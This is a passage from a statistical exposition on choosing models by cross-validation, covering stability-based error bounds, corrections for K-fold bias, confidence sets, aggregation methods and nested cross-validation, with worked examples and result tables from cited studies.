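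Retraining candidate B after removing one example changes its loss by 1 with probability one half, so the mean absolute change is 0.5 for any $n$. But $\varepsilon$ is zero because the increases and decreases in B's loss cancel in the expected risk.

### Guarantees from stability

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function $h$ of $n$ independent examples. If replacing example $i$ can never change $h$ by more than $c_i$, then

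$$\mathbb{P}\big(h-\mathbb{E}[h] \ge x\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2x^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

To apply it to a cross-validation score, suppose that replacing one training example never changes a candidate's loss by more than $\beta$. Now replace one of the $n$ examples. Its own held-out loss changes by at most $L$, which moves the score by at most $L/n$. It also helped to train the models that predict the other folds. Each of those losses changes by at most $\beta$, so together they move the score by at most $\beta$. With $c_i = L/n+\beta$ the inequality becomes

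$$\mathbb{P}\big(|S_j-\mu_j(n-v)| \ge x\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nx^2}{(L+n\beta)^2}\right).$$

Lei's Proposition 2.7 is the leave-one-out version. The bound controls the distance to the expected risk, which Hoeffding's inequality left open. The same argument applies to the refitted model. Replacing one example changes its risk $R_j$ by at most $\beta$, so $R_j$ stays close to $\mu_j(n)$ too. (Here $\beta$ must be valid at both training sizes.) A union bound over all candidates then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

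$$R_w-R_o \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + (L+2n\beta)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4M/\delta)}{n}} .$$

This bound covers the models that go into use, and it contains $n$ instead of the fold size $v$. It is useful only if $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. If $\beta = C/n$, the second term is of order $(L+2C)/\sqrt n$. The bound is then smaller than the Hoeffding bound for the fold-trained models if $C$ is below about $0.6L$ with five folds or $1.1L$ with ten. For larger $C$ the Hoeffding bound is smaller, but it doesn't cover the refit.

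Lei's Theorem 2.5, on leave-one-out cross-validation, needs much less stability. If removing one training example changes the loss by $\eta$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S_j-R_j)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{L^2}{n}+6L\eta .$$

The proof expands the square into $\mathbb{E}[R_j^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[R_jS_j]+\mathbb{E}[S_j^2]$. Apart from a term of order $1/n$, each of the three expectations is the average product of two losses on two different test examples. The models that produce those losses are trained on almost the same data. If the training data were exactly the same, the products would cancel, and $\eta$ limits the difference that one example makes.

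It is enough for $\eta$ to tend to zero, however slowly. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, $\eta \le L/n$, so the leave-one-out score has a mean squared error of at most $7L^2/n$. With zero-one loss and 1,000 examples, the root-mean-square difference between that score and the refitted model's error rate is at most 8.4 percentage points, even though the classifier isn't uniformly stable.

A bound on the mean square is weaker than an exponential one when there are many candidates. The regret is at most $2\max_j|S_j-R_j|$, and the square of a maximum is at most the sum of the squares, so

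$$\mathbb{E}[R_w-R_o] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{M\Big(\frac{L^2}{n}+6L\eta\Big)} .$$

This grows like $\sqrt M$ instead of $\sqrt{\log M}$. For nearest-neighbour stability, zero-one loss and 10,000 examples, it is 9 points with 3 candidates and 53 points with 100.

Accurate scores almost always require some stability. Nachum and colleagues measure it by $\mathbb{E}[(\bar R_j-R_j)^2]$, which they call squared loss stability. They prove that when a candidate's risk varies little from one training set to another, its score can be accurate only if this quantity is small. They show that the condition is needed with a contrived counterexample in which half the labels are 1. When part of the data is missing, the procedure always predicts 0, so the score is the share of ones in the sample. When trained on all the data, it returns a classifier whose error rate equals that share. The score is therefore exactly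 right every time, although the fold-trained models have a different risk.

### The gap that stability allows

McDiarmid's inequality controls only the noise, so $\varepsilon$ needs a bound of its own. Uniform stability supplies one. If $\beta_t \le C/t$, we can add the missing $v$ examples one at a time and sum the changes:

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \sum_{t=n-v+1}^{n}\frac Ct \;\le\; C\log\frac{n}{n-v} \;=\; C\log\frac{K}{K-1} .$$

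This bound comes from *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023). It equals $0.69C$ for two folds, $0.22C$ for five and $0.11C$ for ten. These values don't depend on the sample size $n$, because the influence of each example shrinks like $1/n$ while the number of examples left out grows like $n$. Only leave-one-out brings the bound down to about $C/n$.

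Aghbalou and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general. Their example is a regression with one input, which is $1/H$ or $-1/H$ with equal probability. The outcome is $H$ or $-H$, with the same sign as the input, so the true slope is $H^2$. The candidate is ridge regression with a penalty that weakens as the sample grows, chosen so that the fitted slope after $t$ examples is $\log t$. It is uniformly stable with $C = 2$. As long as $n \le e^H$, the gap between the score and the refitted model's risk is at least $2\log\frac{K}{K-1}\,(1-1/H)$, which is close to the upper bound when $H$ is large. They also prove a similar result, with a factor of $1/3$ instead of 2, for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

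With $H = 7$, $n = 1{,}000$ and five folds, refitting raises the fitted slope from 6.68 to 6.91 and lowers the squared error from 36.54 to 36.16. Every example has the same loss, so there is no noise. If the other candidate is a fixed rule with slope 6.71, its loss is 36.50, so it beats the fold-trained models every time. Selecting it over the refitted model gives a regret of 0.34.

That regret is only about 1% of the loss. Because the losses are nearly $H^2$, the condition $n \le e^H$ forces them to grow with the sample size. (The theorem gives their upper limit as $H$, which looks like a slip.) The result rules out a bound that tends to zero and covers every problem and every candidate with this degree of stability. Aghbalou and colleagues also point out that it doesn't show K-fold cross-validation failing on one fixed problem as $n$ grows. On a fixed problem where more data never raises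 the risk, the gap can't stay at $0.22C$ forever, because the risk would have to fall by that amount each time the sample grew by a quarter, and it would reach zero after at most $L/(0.22C)$ such steps.

### The corrected score

Aghbalou and colleagues recommend a correction that Burman proposed in 1989. Let $T_j$ be the average loss of the refitted model on all $n$ examples, and $T_j^{(-k)}$ the average loss of the $k$-th fold-trained model on the same $n$ examples. The corrected score is

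$$S_j^{\text{corr}} = S_j + T_j - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K T_j^{(-k)} .$$

The last two terms estimate how much the refit changes the risk. In the ridge example the result is exact: $36.54+36.16-36.54 = 36.16$. The correction requires refitting every candidate, not just the winner, so five-fold cross-validation takes six training runs per candidate.

If all candidates are uniformly stable with $\beta_t \le C/t$, selection by the corrected score satisfies, with probability at least $1-6\delta$,

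$$R_w-R_o \;\le\; \frac{12C}{n}+6(4C+2L)\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The term $C\log\frac{K}{K-1}$ has disappeared, so the regret tends to zero for any fixed number of folds. But the constants are too large for practical use. With $C = L = 1$ and ten candidates, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 920,000 examples.

Uniform stability matters more here than for the ordinary score. The nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors on its own training examples (if no two inputs coincide), so $T_j = 0$ and each $T_j^{(-k)}$ contains only the errors on the held-out fold. The corrected score is then $(1-1/K)\,S_j$, regardless of the refit's true error rate. On coin-toss labels with five folds, it averages 0.40, although the true error rate is 0.50. The classifier would usually be chosen over a fixed rule with a risk of 0.45, so for candidates that fit their training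 data perfectly, the correction can cause the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent. The correction does solve the coin-toss case involving B, although the theorem doesn't cover it, because B's corrected score equals the risk of its refitted model, so B wins only when that model is perfect.

Aghbalou and colleagues tested the correction on support vector machines, choosing among 1,000 penalty strengths on eight public data sets. They kept a third of each data set for testing. The first four rows of the table give squared errors, and the others give hinge losses, which penalise predictions that are wrong or barely right.

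| Data set | 3 folds, ordinary | 3 folds, corrected | 5 folds, ordinary | 5 folds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 74.2 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Energy efficiency | 15.5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Fish toxicity | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Concrete strength | 146.9 | 126.5 | 137.1 | 123.6 |
| Raisin varieties | 0.470 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.419 |
| Radar returns | 0.454 | 0.414 | 0.477 | 0.464 |
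| Biodegradability | 0.361 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.357 |
| Audit risk | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

The corrected score led to a lower test loss in every row, and also with four folds. The average reduction was 8% with three folds and 4.5% with five, as one would expect if the smaller training sets caused the problem. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard error of a single test loss, but the two selected models were tested on the same examples, so the comparison is probably more precise than those errors suggest. A lower loss on all eight data sets would also be unlikely by chance.

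### Which learners are stable

Support vector machines and regularised least squares are uniformly stable with $\beta_t \le C/t$ under the usual losses. The constant $C$ grows as the penalty weakens, so the guarantee is poor when the candidates include very weak penalties. If the weakest penalty is fixed in advance, one constant covers all the candidates. Aghbalou and colleagues name nearest neighbours, the Lasso and the boosting method AdaBoost as learners that would need a weaker assumption.

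For stochastic gradient descent with a smooth convex loss, the known upper bound on $\beta_n$ is proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by $n$, so it loosens with longer training. Because the algorithm picks its training examples at random, the usual definition of uniform stability first averages the loss over that randomness. By that definition candidate B is perfectly stable, with $\beta_t = 0$, because its average loss is 0.5 on every example. For randomised learners, Aghbalou and colleagues therefore bound only the average error of the score, which is zero for B. A guarantee for selection requires the loss of each single run to be stable.

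### When more data makes a model worse

Refitting can also increase the risk. Patil and colleagues study double descent, in which the risk peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of features. A standard example is minimum-norm least squares. When several sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, it picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

Take 100 independent Gaussian features, a signal of variance 4 and noise of variance 1, so that always predicting zero has a risk of 5. For fewer than 99 training examples, the expected risk of minimum-norm least squares is

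$$\mu(t) = 4\Big(1-\frac{t}{100}\Big)+\frac{t}{99-t}+1 .$$

The first term is the part of the signal that the model misses, and it shrinks as data are added. The second comes from fitting the noise and grows rapidly as $t$ approaches the number of features. With $n = 90$, the expected risk is 4.0 for models trained in two-fold cross-validation, 4.8 for five folds, 6.3 for ten and 11.4 for the refitted model. Two-fold cross-validation would therefore tend to favour least squares over predicting zero, but the refitted model would have more than twice the risk of predicting zero.

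Patil and colleagues respond by treating the training size as another setting to choose. They train the same procedure on subsamples of various sizes, compare the resulting models on a small validation set, and use the best one without refitting it. In this example, training on about 50 of the 90 examples would give an expected risk of 4.0. They prove that, under mild conditions, as the sample size and the number of features grow together, the selected model's risk approaches the lowest that the procedure can reach at any training size up to the full sample. In their simulations, averaging models from several subsamples of the same size reduced the risk further, especially near the peak.

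## Alternatives to taking the lowest score

A model can have a slightly lower cross-validation error than the others by chance alone, and choosing the model with the lowest error doesn't account for this. The methods below either choose a different model when the errors are close or combine several models.

### The one-standard-error rule

Leo Breiman and colleagues proposed the best-known alternative in 1984, for decision trees. It chooses the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the lowest, where "simplest" might mean the shallowest tree or the fewest features. The standard error is usually the standard deviation of the lowest-scoring candidate's $K$ fold averages divided by $\sqrt K$, so the rule needs no further training.

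This standard error is a rough estimate. In the example with three trees, the medium tree made 4, 3, 5, 3 and 4 mistakes on five folds of 20 patients. The standard error from the fold averages is 1.9 points, so the rule still selects the medium tree, because the shallow tree's error is 3 points higher. The formula for 100 independent losses gives 3.9 points, so the rule selects the shallow tree. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is typically off by about a third, and both formulas ignore the dependence between folds. The definition also varies in practice. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, defines the rule with one standard error but describes its chosen model as within one standard *deviation* of the best. With five folds, the standard deviation of the fold averages is 2.2 times the standard error.

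A better estimate wouldn't fix the rule's main weakness, which is that the standard error measures the noise in one score, while the choice depends on the difference between two. Take Yang's example again, where one model always predicts 0 and the other predicts the training average. Suppose there are 10,000 observations and the true mean is ten standard errors from zero, so the data clearly show that it isn't zero. Predicting the average improves the score by about 1.0% of the noise variance, which is less than the score's standard error of about 1.4%. The rule will therefore usually choose the model that predicts 0, although that model's excess risk is about 100 times the other's.

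The one-standard-error rule also has a weaker guarantee. If every score is within $t$ of its risk, the lowest-scoring model's regret is at most $2t$, but the regret of the rule's choice can be $2t$ plus one standard error. According to *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025), Chen and Yang (2021) found in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* that the rule often selects variables better but frequently predicts worse.

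### Confidence sets

*Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) uses the differences between candidates' errors to test each candidate $j$ against all the others, and keeps $j$ unless it is significantly worse than at least one of them.

1. For every other candidate $i$, compute the difference between the two held-out losses on each of the $n$ examples.
2. Subtract each fold's average difference, and let $\hat\sigma_{ji}$ be the standard deviation of what remains.
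3. Compute the largest standardised deficit,
$$T_j = \max_{i\ne j}\frac{\sqrt n\,(S_j-S_i)}{\hat\sigma_{ji}} .$$
4. Simulate how large $T_j$ would be by chance. Multiply each example's centred differences by one random standard normal number, recompute the maximum, and repeat a few hundred times. Using the same number for all of an example's differences preserves their correlations.
5. Keep candidate $j$ if at least a share $\alpha$ of the simulated maxima exceed $T_j$. Lei recommends $\alpha = 0.05$.

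The model with the lowest score has a $T_j$ of at most zero, so the test never rejects it if $\alpha$ is below one half and there are enough simulations.

Suppose two classifiers make 190 and 200 mistakes on the same 1,000 examples. The one-standard-error rule allows a gap of about 1.2 percentage points here, so it accepts the second classifier if it is simpler, regardless of which examples each gets wrong. The confidence set depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. If that happens on 100 examples, the gap is one standard error of the difference and both classifiers stay in the set. If it happens on only 20, and the first classifier is right on 15 of them, the gap is 2.2 standard errors and the second classifier is excluded.

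For a single hold-out set, the best trained model stays in the confidence set with probability at least about $1-\alpha$ in large samples. A candidate drops out almost surely if it trails the best model by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\log(\max(M,n))/n}$ standard deviations of the loss difference. For $K$ folds, the 2017 paper justifies the set only under a simplified model that ignores the dependence between folds. Lei's later survey proves coverage for $K$ folds if the loss *differences* are stable enough, a condition that two similar Lassos can fail. In both versions, "best" refers to the fold-trained models, so the set can miss the candidate that would be best after the refit.

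The survey also describes a simpler set, built by computing a separate interval for each candidate and keeping every candidate whose interval has a lower end below all the upper ends. This set is often much too large because separate intervals ignore the correlation between the scores.

What should a user do with several survivors? The survey suggests three uses:

- Study only the survivors further, for instance with new data.
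- When building a model one variable at a time, stop once the current model survives a comparison with every one-variable extension.
- Choose among the survivors on other grounds, such as simplicity or a variable that subject knowledge favours.

Someone who cares only about prediction has little reason to choose a model other than the winner, which almost always has the strongest support of all the survivors. Someone looking for the true model has reason to choose the simplest survivor instead. In classical linear regression, the probability that this is the true model approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even with ordinary five-fold splits, provided $\alpha$ falls to zero more slowly than $1/n$. In Lei's simulated regressions, which had 16 possible sets of variables, the simplest survivor often left out relevant variables with 40 observations but was always correct with 320 or more. Ordinary cross-validation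 didn't improve with more data.

The method needs no extra model fits. Its running time grows with the square of $M$, but it took under five seconds with 50 candidates and a few hundred examples.

### Penalising unstable candidates

Cory-Wright and Gómez keep the idea of minimising a score but add a penalty to it. They choose the candidate with the lowest value of

$$S_j+\lambda H_j,\qquad H_j=\max_k\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big|\ell\big(f_j^{(-k)},Z_i\big)-\ell\big(f_j,Z_i\big)\Big| ,$$

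where $f_j$ is the candidate's model trained on all the data. $H_j$ measures how much the losses change when one fold is missing from the training set, for the fold where this matters most. Unlike most definitions of stability, it can be computed from the sample.

The analyst uses an outer cross-validation loop to choose the weight $\lambda$ from a short list that includes $\lambda=0$, which is ordinary cross-validation. For each outer fold and each $\lambda$, the analyst selects a candidate by penalised cross-validation on the remaining data and tests it on the outer fold. The final selection uses all the data and the $\lambda$ with the lowest total loss.

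The theory behind the penalty is an upper bound on each candidate's risk after the refit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all candidates and all $\lambda$ at once,

$$R_j \;\le\; S_j+\lambda H_j+b_\lambda+L\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KM/\delta)}{2v}} .$$

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so minimising $S_j+\lambda H_j$ minimises the bound, but this doesn't prove that it reduces regret. $H_j$ counts changes in either direction, so it penalises a candidate whose loss falls when the missing fold returns as much as one whose loss rises by the same amount. When learning curves cross, the candidate that improves most from the refit can be the right choice, but the penalty makes it less likely to be selected. The term $b_\lambda$ can also be large for flexible learners, because it has to cover every possible training set.

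Cory-Wright and Gómez show in a ridge regression model that, in the large-sample limit with two candidate settings, the penalty lowers the expected error when the signal is weak relative to the noise and raises it when the signal is strong. In a simulation with 20 observations and 20 features, the penalty reduced the error by up to 6% with weak signals and increased it by up to 2% with strong ones.

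They also tested several rules on 13 real data sets, using a decision tree and a linear regression limited to a few features. The table gives the average change in test error relative to ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

| Rule | Sparse regression | Decision trees | Running time, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty | −5.6% | −6.8% | 18 and 42 times |
| Ordinary score averaged over 20 partitions | −3.1% | +2.7% | 22 and 20 times |
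| One-standard-error rule | +4.6% | +9.7% | almost unchanged |
| Simplest survivor in Lei's set | +20.6% | +20.7% | almost unchanged to 1.1 times |
| Most stable candidate no more complex than the winner | +24.7% | +27.2% | almost unchanged |

The gain in sparse regression is uneven. The test error fell on four data sets, rose on five and was unchanged to the reported precision on four, and roughly half of the average gain came from one data set with 120 observations and 200 features. The gain for trees is more widespread, with improvements on nine of the 13 data sets. But individual results are noisy. On the smallest data set, with 25 observations, the penalty lowered the error of sparse regression by 14% and raised that of trees by 34%. The last row suggests that stability is a poor criterion by itself, because a model that hardly responds to the data is very stable.

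### Averaging the winners of several splits

Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle (2019), in *Aggregated Hold-Out*, study a method that picks the best-scoring model on each split and then averages the predictions of the chosen models. Cross-validation instead averages the scores across splits before picking a single candidate. In aggregated hold-out, the chosen candidate may differ from split to split. The chosen models are not refit, so every model in the average has been tested on held-out examples.

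Averaging is safe when the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as squared and absolute error are. The loss of an average prediction is then at most the average of the losses, so for models $f_1,\dots,f_V$ from $V$ splits,

$$R\Big(\frac1V\sum_{s=1}^V f_s\Big)\;\le\;\frac1V\sum_{s=1}^V R(f_s) .$$

The expected risk is therefore no higher than with a single hold-out set of the same size, so any upper bound on the hold-out's expected risk also applies here. Some related methods average the *settings* of the winners instead. They don't have this guarantee, because the risk need not be a convex function of a setting.

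Maillard and colleagues prove an oracle inequality for kernel regression, where the candidates differ in the strength of a penalty. The loss has to be convex and grow at most in proportion to the error, but the outcomes can be unbounded. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{avg}}]\;\le\;(1+\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j\mathcal{E}_j\big]+r_\epsilon ,$$

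where $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the excess risk of candidate $j$ after training on $n-v$ examples. Under a version of the variance condition, $r_\epsilon$ is the largest of three terms. One is proportional to $\log(vM)/(\epsilon v)$, and the other two shrink faster but grow as the weakest penalty on the list approaches zero. The comparison is with candidates trained on $n-v$ examples, so the method gives up whatever they would gain from the rest.

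Zero-one loss isn't convex, and averaging class labels makes no sense, so the natural substitute is a majority vote. A vote can do worse than each of its members. Suppose three classifiers each err on 20% of patients, and each pair of them shares its mistakes on a different 10%. The vote then errs on 30% of patients, because two of the three classifiers are wrong on each of them. Maillard and colleagues can still bound the vote's excess risk, but with a factor of 3 in front of the oracle's excess risk. Their argument allows any factor above 2.

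Skipping the refit helps with the candidate that tosses a coin each time it is trained. Cross-validation with five large folds had an expected risk of 0.475 in that example. On each split, aggregated hold-out keeps the coin-tossing candidate's model only if it came out right, and otherwise keeps the fixed rule, which has a risk of 0.45. A vote over five splits is perfect half the time and matches the fixed rule otherwise, so its expected risk is 0.225.

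In simulations of kernel regression with 500 observations and 18 penalties, aggregated hold-out beat cross-validation when both used at least five splits and trained on at least half of the data. With ten splits and 60% to 90% of the data for training, it beat even the best-tuned version of cross-validation. It sometimes beat the oracle too, which is possible because it averages candidates and the oracle is only the best single one. In a nearest-neighbour classification problem, where aggregated hold-out takes a vote, it needed about ten splits to be clearly better than cross-validation, and both methods had at least four times the oracle's excess risk. Maillard and colleagues recommend at least ten splits with 80% of the data for training, but they have no proof that the method beats cross-validation in general.

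Training takes about as much computation as cross-validation with the same splits. Prediction can take $V$ times as long if the models can't be merged into one, and an average of several models is harder to interpret.

### Weighted combinations

Another alternative is to average the candidates' predictions. Suppose again that one model gives every patient a 40% chance of readmission, the other gives every patient 60%, and the true share is close to 50%. With squared error and 100 held-out patients, picking the model with the lower error has an expected regret of at most about 0.0034. At the gap between the two models' risks where regret reaches that maximum, the average prediction of 50% has a risk 0.0025 below that of the better model.

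The reason is an identity for squared loss. If the weights $a_j$ are non-negative and sum to 1, the combination $f_a=\sum_j a_jf_j$ has risk

$$R(f_a)=\sum_j a_jR(f_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_a(f_j(X))\big] ,$$

where the variance measures how much the predictions for the same input $X$ differ, with the candidates weighted by $a$. Picking one candidate at random with probabilities $a_j$ would cost the first term. Averaging gets a discount that grows with the disagreement. When two candidates disagree a lot, the discount is large. When they hardly disagree, the noise in their score difference is small as well, so choosing between them is easy or unimportant.

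A rule that picks one candidate never gets this reduction. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008) prove in *Learning by mirror averaging* that, for squared loss, any such rule has worst-case regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log M/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples available for comparing fixed candidates. In their example, one candidate is better than all the others by $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\log M/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. By chance, one of the others scores too low by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M/n}$, nearly three times the gap, so no rule can reliably find the best one. Weighted combinations can guarantee regret of order $\log M/n$, even when no candidate is close to the best possible predictor.

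Equal weights won't achieve this, because most of the list may be poor. Choosing the weights with the lowest held-out loss doesn't either, because with many candidates the weights themselves overfit. Q-aggregation is a compromise. Lan and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection*, use it to combine models of how much a treatment would change each person's outcome. For candidates already trained on other data, it chooses the weights that minimise

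$$\tfrac12\,S(a)+\tfrac12\sum_j a_jS_j ,$$

where $S(a)$ is the held-out loss of the combination. With squared loss, this equals $\sum_j a_jS_j$ minus *half* the measured disagreement. Without any credit for disagreement, the lowest score would get all the weight. With full credit, the method would return the best-fitting mixture.

With two candidates there is a formula. If $D$ is the mean squared difference between their predictions, candidate 1 gets the weight

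$$a_1=\frac12+\frac{S_2-S_1}{D} ,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose 53 of the 100 patients return. The scores are 0.254 for the model that predicts 60% and 0.266 for the one that predicts 40%, and $D$ is 0.04. The 60% model gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined prediction is 56%. Taking the lowest score would give 60%. If the scores differed by 0.02 or more, Q-aggregation would also use only the better one.

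For bounded squared loss and $v$ held-out examples, the guarantee has the form

$$R(f_a)\;\le\;\min_jR(f_j)+C\,\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{v}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Lan and Syrgkanis have a further error term, because nobody observes the same person both with and without treatment and the loss itself has to be estimated. Their constants are large. With ten candidates and outcomes and predictions between −1 and 1, the part of the bound that depends on $M$ is 0.26 for 1,000 held-out examples and 0.026 for 10,000. The slow bound on the winner's expected regret is 0.31 and 0.098. In their experiments, on synthetic data and data based on five real studies, combinations were more robust than any single method, and Q-aggregation often improved on simpler ways of combining.

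Older methods give each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with its total loss. Juditsky and colleagues average these weights over the course of the sample and get an expected regret of order $\log M/n$. But *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) points out that exponential-weight methods can have much larger regret on an unlucky sample. *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) proves that Q-aggregation achieves the optimal rate both on average and with high probability.

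Hedging could in principle slow a method down on easy problems, where one candidate is clearly best and choosing the lowest score finds it with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) prove in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* that Q-aggregation keeps this property for any finite list of candidates. Of the nine methods they compared, only Q-aggregation had both guarantees in their strongest form.

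Finding the weights takes little computation because it is a convex optimisation problem that needs no new model fits. Every candidate with a positive weight has to run at prediction time, but a greedy version with the same guarantee uses at most two candidates. The guarantee requires a loss with enough curvature, which zero-one loss lacks, and candidates trained on data separate from the held-out examples. It doesn't cover computing the weights from K-fold scores and then refitting every candidate on all the data.

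## Estimating the winner's risk with nested cross-validation and corrections

A fair estimate of the final model's risk requires examples that played no part in choosing it, whatever the selection rule. With plenty of data, the analyst can set some aside until the end. Nested cross-validation gets a similar result from a small data set by repeating the whole selection several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data and testing the selected model on it.

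### The nested procedure

Suppose there are 200 examples, 20 candidates, five outer folds and five inner folds.

1. Cut the 200 examples into five outer folds of 40 and put one aside. The other 160 are the outer training set.
2. Cut these 160 into five inner folds of 32. Train every candidate five times, each time on 128 examples, and score it on the 32 left out. The candidate with the lowest average loss wins.
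3. Refit the winner on all 160 examples.
4. Test the refitted model once on the 40 examples of the outer fold.
5. Do the same for the other four outer folds. The average of the 200 outer losses is the nested estimate.
6. To get the model for actual use, run the selection again on all 200 examples and refit its winner on all 200.

Each outer fold takes $5 \times 20 + 1 = 101$ training runs, so the estimate takes 505. The final model takes another 101. In general, the estimate needs $K_{\text{out}}(K_{\text{in}}M+1)$ runs. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the same formula but count only one extra run for the final model. One run is enough if a rule fixed in advance, such as majority vote, picks the final candidate from the inner winners. The outer tests then evaluate a slightly different procedure from the one that produced the final model.

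The table shows how the fold numbers change the sizes and the cost for 200 examples and 20 candidates.

| Outer folds | Inner folds | Outer training size | Outer fold size | Inner training size | Runs for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 160 | 40 | about 107 | 305 |
| 5 | 5 | 160 | 40 | 128 | 505 |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | 40 | 144 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 5 | 180 | 20 | 144 | 1,010 |
| 200 | 5 | 199 | 1 | about 159 | 20,200 |

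Using more outer folds brings the size of each outer training set closer to 200 but doesn't add test examples, because each example is tested exactly once. If the losses were independent and the error rate were 20%, the standard error of the nested estimate would be 2.8 percentage points for any number of outer folds. For a single outer fold of 40 examples, it would be 6.3 points, so large differences between outer folds are normal.

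The number of inner folds affects which candidate wins. With more folds, the candidates train on more data and their ranking is closer to the ranking after the refit. Each inner score averages 160 losses regardless of the number of inner folds, while each score in the final selection averages 200, so the inner scores are roughly 12% noisier. Baygin and colleagues consider three inner folds often adequate for ranking candidates, and going from five to three cuts the inner runs by 40%. The final selection should then also use three folds, or the estimate will again be for a different procedure.

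### What the estimate describes

Selecting a candidate by cross-validation and refitting it is a learning procedure, since it takes a training set and returns a model. Nested cross-validation is ordinary cross-validation of this whole procedure. Let $\mu_{\text{sel}}(t)$ be the expected risk of the model that the procedure returns from $t$ examples. The analyst fixed the procedure before seeing the data, so the nested estimate is unbiased for $\mu_{\text{sel}}(160)$.

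The final model is trained on all 200 examples, and its expected risk $\mu_{\text{sel}}(200)$ is usually a little lower. The estimate averages over the models that the procedure might produce, so it isn't specific to the final model or to any one candidate. The medium tree may win in three outer folds and the shallow tree in two, and the final selection may choose either. This variation belongs in the estimate because the procedure's choice would also vary on fresh data. But an analyst who keeps the winner from the outer fold with the lowest error has made another selection, and the estimate no longer applies. Baygin and colleagues suggest reporting how often each candidate won, as a sign of how stable the selection is.

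Because $\mu_{\text{sel}}$ includes the selection regret, the nested estimate can be well above the risk of the best candidate and still be accurate. Nesting does not reduce that regret, because step 6 selects the same model with or without the outer loop.

### Nested estimates that were too high

Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on simulated gene data. On data of this kind, the winner's ordinary cross-validation error averaged 37.8%, while its true error was 50%. They left out one of the 40 samples at a time and repeated the tuning on the other 39. For shrunken centroids on data without signal, the nested estimate averaged 54.2%. For the support vector machine, they added a signal by making 10 of the 6,000 genes differ by one standard deviation between the classes. The nested estimate then averaged 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

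They attribute both gaps to the tested classifiers having 39 training samples and the final one having 40. That can't be right for the data without signal, where the true error is 50% at any training size. It is also implausible for the other data, because if one more sample lowered the error by 3.3 points, another ten at that rate would bring it to zero.

A likelier cause is that, with classes of equal size, leaving out a sample makes its class the minority in the training data, as in the majority-rule example. If the tuned classifier always predicted the larger class on one data set in twelve, and guessed on the rest, its average error would be 54.2%. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, suspect that the same mismatch causes extreme failures of leave-one-out. They recommend keeping the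 number of folds low enough that each fold can have about the same mix of classes as the full data.

### Corrections from the scores of single folds

Several cheaper methods reuse the held-out losses from ordinary cross-validation and need no further training. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, estimate the optimism by comparing the winner with the best candidate on each fold. If $S_j^{(k)}$ is the average loss of candidate $j$ on fold $k$, they add

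$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[S_w^{(k)}-\min_j S_j^{(k)}\Big]$$

to the winner's score. Suppose the three trees made these mistakes on five folds of 20 patients:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 22 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Deep | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Fewest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The medium tree wins with 19 mistakes in 100 cases. Adding up the fewest mistakes any candidate made on each fold gives 16. The correction is the difference, 3 in 100, which raises the error estimate from 0.19 to 0.22.

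Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried this correction on gene measurements from 128 patients, 40 of whom had tumours of the central nervous system. They used half of the patients for 10-fold cross-validation and the other half as a test set. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, the correction added 2.7 percentage points, and the test error was 8%. Over 100 random splits, the corrected estimate averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

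The method can overcorrect badly. In the Gaussian model for tied candidates, the winner's score is too low by $s\,g(M)$ on average, which is its optimism. The scores on a single fold are noisier by a factor of $\sqrt K$, so the lowest of them is too low by $\sqrt K\,s\,g(M)$ on average. The correction is the difference, $(\sqrt K-1)\,s\,g(M)$, which equals the optimism for four folds but is 1.24 times the optimism for five folds and 2.16 times for ten. Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations without signal, which had 40 observations, 1,000 features and a true error of 50%, come close to these ratios.

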